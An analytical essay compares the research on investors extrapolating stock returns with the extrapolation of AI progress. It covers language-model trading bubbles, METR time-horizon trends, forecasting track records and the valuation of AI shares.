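Bordalo and colleagues tested whether high prices predict low returns because investors require lower returns or because they are too optimistic about growth. If the first explanation is right, disappointing growth shouldn't explain the low returns. They removed the part of returns that was correlated with later changes and errors in growth forecasts, then checked whether the ratio of prices to dividends could still predict the rest. Over one year, it did almost as well as before. Over five years, its estimated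 effect shrank by about 80%, which suggests that most of its long-run predictive power comes from investors being too optimistic and then disappointed.

That is good evidence for the role of beliefs, but it assumes that analysts don't simply revise their forecasts when prices move. If they did, the test would remove some price changes that had other causes. Once earnings were taken into account, the past year's stock return explained almost none of the forecast revisions, but the price-dividend ratio did help explain them, so analysts may still be responding to prices to some extent. Required returns may well change too, but a theory that explains price movements by required returns alone also has to explain why investors say they expect high returns at market peaks.

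### Beliefs that people barely act on

Extrapolators can move prices only if they trade on their beliefs, and most people do so surprisingly little. Giglio and colleagues compared Vanguard clients' survey answers with their portfolios. Clients who expected stocks to return one percentage point more held only about 0.65 percentage points more of their portfolio in stocks. In a standard model by the economist Robert Merton, with no trading costs or other obstacles, the difference would be 4.25 percentage points.

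Part of the gap comes from imprecise survey answers, which make beliefs look less important than they are. The researchers corrected for this using two measures of each person's expected return, which raised the figure to 1.1. Taxes, inattention and lack of confidence explain some of the rest. The link is much stronger among clients who most closely resemble the investors in Merton's model.

Many people don't trade when they change their minds. A change in beliefs doesn't make a client more likely to trade, but it affects whether those who trade buy or sell. During the COVID crash, the most optimistic third of clients became much more pessimistic, yet their selling reduced the share of stocks in their portfolios by only about one percentage point.

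The expected return in Gallup's survey fell 10.4 points between January 2000 and February 2009. At 0.65 points of stock per point of expected return, investors would respond by cutting their stock holdings by about 7 percentage points of their portfolios. The corrected figure implies a cut of 11 points, and Merton's model implies 44. These numbers are only a rough guide, since the estimates mostly come from comparing different people rather than following the same people through a boom.

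Even a small shift in demand can move prices a lot if nobody is eager to take the other side. In the two-trader model, dividing both groups' demand by six leaves every price unchanged because only their relative strength matters. The effect on prices therefore depends on how strongly other investors respond when prices look wrong. Giglio and colleagues report that institutional investors hold 2 to 4 percentage points more in US stocks for each extra point of return they expect over safe assets. Institutions respond more than individuals do, but investment mandates often limit how far they can adjust their holdings. So it is plausible that beliefs move the market even when investors act on them only weakly, but these portfolio figures don't measure the size of the effect.

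### Who sells to the extrapolators

Investors as a group can't buy more shares unless someone supplies them. Greenwood and Shleifer suggest that companies supply them by issuing new shares when investors are keen to buy. The number of companies going public each month has a correlation of 0.60 with expectations in the Gallup survey, and also rises when money flows into stock funds.

Greenwood and Shleifer call this evidence tentative. They see companies as some of the rational investors in the market, but chief financial officers extrapolate stock returns much as Gallup's respondents do. If these officers expect the market to keep rising, it is odd that their companies sell shares then.

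Companies may sell shares during booms because they need the money. Giglio and colleagues describe a study in which a one-point rise in finance chiefs' expected earnings growth preceded a 0.6-point rise in investment growth over the following year. A company could therefore sell shares to pay for an expansion without thinking they were overpriced. Share sales during booms also fit the rival explanation that investors require low returns at those times, which makes raising money cheap. So we can't tell from the sales why investors want the shares.

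### Bubbles among AI traders

Researchers can watch the whole loop in a simulated market, where they know the true value of a share and every trader's forecast. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, built one with trading agents that run on language models. In the basic version, 20 copies of the same model each started with 100 units of cash and four shares, and traded for 20 rounds. Cash earned 5% a round and each share paid an average dividend of 0.7, so a share was worth 0.7/0.05, or 14. Ouyang and Sui told the agents this value and promised them 14 for each share at the end.

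Across the fourteen models tested, the agents still extrapolated. For each extra percentage point of return in the latest round, they raised their forecast by about 0.12 points for the next round and by 0.4 to 0.6 points over ten rounds. Agents with higher forecasts were more likely to buy. On average, prices rose above 14 and later fell back.

The average combines very different results across models. With Llama 3.1 70B or GPT-4o mini, the price typically differed from the share's value of 14 by more than 10. With six of the other models, including DeepSeek V3 and the newer Llama 3.3 70B, it typically differed by 0.6 or less.

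Ouyang and Sui also changed the agents' behaviour by changing their instructions. The average price was about 17 without special instructions, 20.2 when they encouraged extrapolation and 14.7 when they discouraged it. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than anything in the stock market data. The agents may still have known what a share was worth, since their written reasoning during bubbles more often mentioned buying overpriced shares to sell to someone else.

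All fourteen models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind today's best, so the results may be a poor guide to current systems. *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports that GPT-5 Mini and two of Google's Gemini Flash models forecast the true value and produced almost no overpricing, while the less capable Qwen3-14B produced large bubbles.

Adding a more rational model to the market didn't always reduce mispricing. When Ouyang and Sui mixed agents running on DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini, prices were much closer to 14 than with GPT-4o mini alone. But in some other pairings, the mispricing was about as bad as with the more bubble-prone model alone.

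## Extrapolating AI progress

Many forecasts of AI extend a rising trend, much as the investors Gallup surveyed did. Whether this is the same mistake depends on how persistent AI progress is, and AI's record so far looks very different from that of stock returns.

The trend line usually comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR plots each new model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

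To measure a horizon, METR times skilled people on each task, then runs the AI model on the same tasks. It fits a curve in which the model's chance of success, p, falls as the task's length, t, rises:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

More capable models have a higher α, and β is how much each doubling of task length lowers the left side. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β. With an α of 3, a β of 0.6 and time in minutes, the horizon is 32 minutes. The same model would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about six and a half minutes, so people can't necessarily rely on a model for every task shorter than its horizon.

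### How much the choice of trend matters

METR first estimated in 2025 that horizons doubled about every seven months. After revising its tasks in January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days over the whole record but 131 days since 2023. A forecaster who sees a recent speed-up like this has to decide how much of it will persist. The table starts from a one-hour horizon and covers the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026.

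| Share of the extra speed that lasts | Doubling time | Horizon after 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 7 hours |
| Half | 4.8 months | 18 hours |
| All | 3.6 months | 47 hours |

Going from one hour to 27 hours would mean a doubling every 4.2 months, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks, so they can't show which row was right.

### The case for calling it naive

METR has few tasks at the lengths that now matter most. Its earlier suite had about 230 tasks, the shortest taking one second and the longest between 20 and 30 hours. METR (2026) warned in March that the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The uncertainty was greater for the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. One of the original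 study's main researchers admitted in a note for METR to having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times, including those for tasks that no human had completed. Plausible errors could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but they never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time.

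A steady doubling time also needn't mean steady progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each task was for AI and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. They don't dispute the exponential growth, and when they scored models on ability without converting it into human time, the scores followed almost the same path as METR's chart. But they see no reason why longer tasks must follow the old pattern. Even if models keep improving at the same rate, horizons will grow much faster if difficulty rises slowly with length beyond 30 hours, and will stall if it rises steeply.

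Several curves can also fit the past equally well. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four curves to METR's data up to GPT-5.2. The table shows when each curve reaches a horizon of one month and when it reaches 125 years, a threshold some forecasters use for an AI that could automate coding.

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
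| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

These are average estimates, each with a margin of several months to a few years. More elaborate models have the same problem. A METR researcher notes that in one well-known forecasting model, changing a single assumption about how fast growth accelerates can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

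People also extend the trend to work that METR never tested. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes readers for treating a software benchmark as a forecast for knowledge workers in general. When METR applied its method to other kinds of tasks, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

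Even in AI research, the gap between tests and daily work seems large. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That suggests a time horizon of perhaps two or three hours on OpenAI's own work, about a tenth of METR's top figure, though the models and tasks differ.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much bigger gap at the 80% horizon. A projection based on METR's trend gives 26.7 hours for the best models in September, but OpenAI's internal data imply about 12 minutes. Part of this gap comes from comparing different models, and the ratio fell from 133 to 33 when Naam matched them. The 26.7 hours is also projected, not measured, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening,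 which would mean that METR's trend overstates the pace of progress on real work as well as the level. But this claim relies on OpenAI's figures from June to October, and four months is a short time from which to infer a slower trend.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. A plausible cause is that companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and works best where a computer can check them. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics. When Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according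 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

These results show that AI is still weak at open-ended work, but they don't show that it is improving slowly at it, because measuring improvement requires tests at several dates. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score. Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly.

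Finally, growth in the inputs may slow. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers. Another post, *METR Time Horizons*, calculated early in 2026 that horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of compute. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same pace METR reported in November, so that slowdown had not yet appeared.

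### The forecasting record

Forecasts of AI progress were mostly too low, whereas they should have been too high if projecting AI trends were the same mistake investors make. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in geopolitical forecasting, were among those who underestimated progress most.

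| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
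| AI solves an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, on fluid flow, in September 2026 |

Todd's explanation fits the table of doubling times above. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last or revert to the old one, so Todd often forecast something halfway between. In effect, Todd expected about half of the extra speed to last, but nearly all of it did.

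But this is one 18-month period in which almost everything moved fast, and the outcomes aren't independent of one another. Such a period makes trend-followers look good, somewhat as the end of a bull market makes stock-market optimists look good.

Bolder forecasts tended to be too high, though not always by much. Progress has been slower than in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025 in which AI automates its own development within a few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, found that progress on its numerical predictions ran at about 65% of the pace they had described, and later revised this to about 75%. Todd puts it at 70% to 90%, which makes the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions. It counts four misses among the five it has settled,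 including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five prominent predictions are hardly a fair sample, but they show that some people made very high forecasts of what AI would do to the world while forecasts of benchmark scores were low. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Ajeya Cotra's revision of a forecast shows how hard it is to tell a sensible update from an overreaction. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about 5 for a model released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass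 100 hours by December.

METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the first forecast than to the second. It would be unfair to count this as overreaction, which economists identify by a large upward revision followed by a disappointing outcome. Cotra's guess was about tasks like those in the old suite, and the new ones are harder. The 12-hour estimate was also very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, because the old suite had few tasks left that could challenge the best models.

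### Underestimating compounding

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate compounding growth. The psychologists William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria demonstrated it in 1975 by showing people series of numbers that grew exponentially and asking them to continue the series. The answers were far too low, and explaining exponential growth didn't help.

The error is easy to make with time horizons. A horizon of one hour that doubles every four months reaches 8 hours after a year. Someone who expects the same 7-hour gain each year will predict 15 hours after two years and 22 after three. If the doubling continues, the horizon will actually be 64 hours and then 512. This person expects progress to continue but greatly underestimates it, so extrapolating a trend is not the same as overestimating it. METR's chart avoids the problem by using a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling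 looks like a straight line.

Concluding that AI progress has stalled after a few quiet months is also extrapolation. At one doubling every seven months, three months of normal progress would raise the horizon by only 35%, and at the faster pace by about 80%. Both increases are smaller than the usual twofold error in a single estimate, so a quarter with no visible gain is weak evidence that progress has stalled. Vanguard's clients made a similar inference in April 2025, when they expected losses after a few bad weeks.

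### Where the comparison with markets fails

Optimism about shares tends to raise their prices and so lower their future returns. Optimism about AI can instead make rapid progress more likely, because investors who expect it give companies money for chips and researchers. Anthropic's recent stock-market flotation, which Newsroom America called a "blockbuster", is an example of such optimism raising money for an AI company.

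AI can also speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast, mostly because AI was helping with the research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

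The estimate led forecasters to revise their predictions substantially. Days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all predicted that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would probably arrive in 2027. Previously, even the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their revision is reasonable if the speed-up lasts, but it is an overreaction if the speed-up was partly a lucky run of models.

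The strongest reason not to equate the two kinds of forecast is that AI trends have been more persistent than stock returns. A good year for the stock market is almost no help in predicting the next one, whereas AI time horizons have kept growing exponentially since 2019. In the laboratory, people extrapolated far too much when changes didn't last and about the right amount when they did. So extrapolating recent trends could work quite well for forecasting AI, even though it misleads investors.

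Past persistence doesn't guarantee that AI trends will continue, however. The whole record comes from years in which companies kept spending more on AI, so it can't show what would happen if spending stopped growing. If disappointed investors withdrew their money, compute would grow more slowly, so a fall in share prices could slow AI progress. Strong revenue would reduce this effect, since companies could then pay for more of the chips themselves.

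### AI progress and AI shares

Someone can be right about AI and still lose money on AI shares. Suppose a company earns $1 a share and investors pay $60 for it because they expect rapid growth. Over five years its profits triple, growing about 25% a year. If investors then pay 20 times earnings, a more ordinary multiple, the share is still worth $60, and its owners have earned only dividends. Investors did much worse after the dot-com boom ended in 2000, even though internet use kept growing. The Nasdaq index fell by more than three-quarters and took 15 years to regain its peak.

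Profits also don't always grow as fast as revenue. danluu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* shows that Meta's revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026, so Zitron, a technology critic, was wrong to describe the company as "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. But Meta's operating profit rose only 10% in that half-year, so a shareholder who had projected profits from revenue would have been too optimistic.

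Vanguard's modest forecast for US stocks is compatible with fast AI progress, since the forecast depends on what investors have already paid. But the forecast and the investor surveys cover the whole market, so they don't show what people expect from AI companies. Whether AI companies' shares are overpriced depends on how much growth their buyers are counting on, which a chart of time horizons doesn't measure.

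### Making a projection less naive

A careful projection starts with the inputs to AI progress, such as compute. Suppose, very roughly, that each doubling of the horizon requires a fixed amount of growth in compute. If compute grew half as fast, the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 7.2, which is about the old pace. Someone who expects the faster trend to continue should be able to say who will pay for the compute, or why AI's own contribution to research will make up for a shortfall.

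The next step is to try several curves and report the range, because a single date or number would hide the uncertainty. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, a year of doubling every seven months gives about 90 hours, while doubling every 3.6 months gives about 270. A twofold measurement error in either direction widens the range to between 45 and 540 hours. If AI research doubled the pace again, the answer would be about 2,700 hours, which is more than a working year and far longer than any task METR has used.

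It also helps to say in advance what would count against the projection. A horizon below 45 hours on the same kind of tasks in November 2027 would mean progress had fallen behind even the old trend. A sustained cut in spending on compute would be a reason to lower the forecast before then.

A forecast should also rest on data about the kind of work being forecast. Someone who wants to know when AI could run a research project at OpenAI would do better to start from the two or three hours that its agents manage there than from METR's 27 hours. How fast agents are improving at that work is much less certain, because OpenAI's public record of it covers months, compared with seven years for METR's chart.
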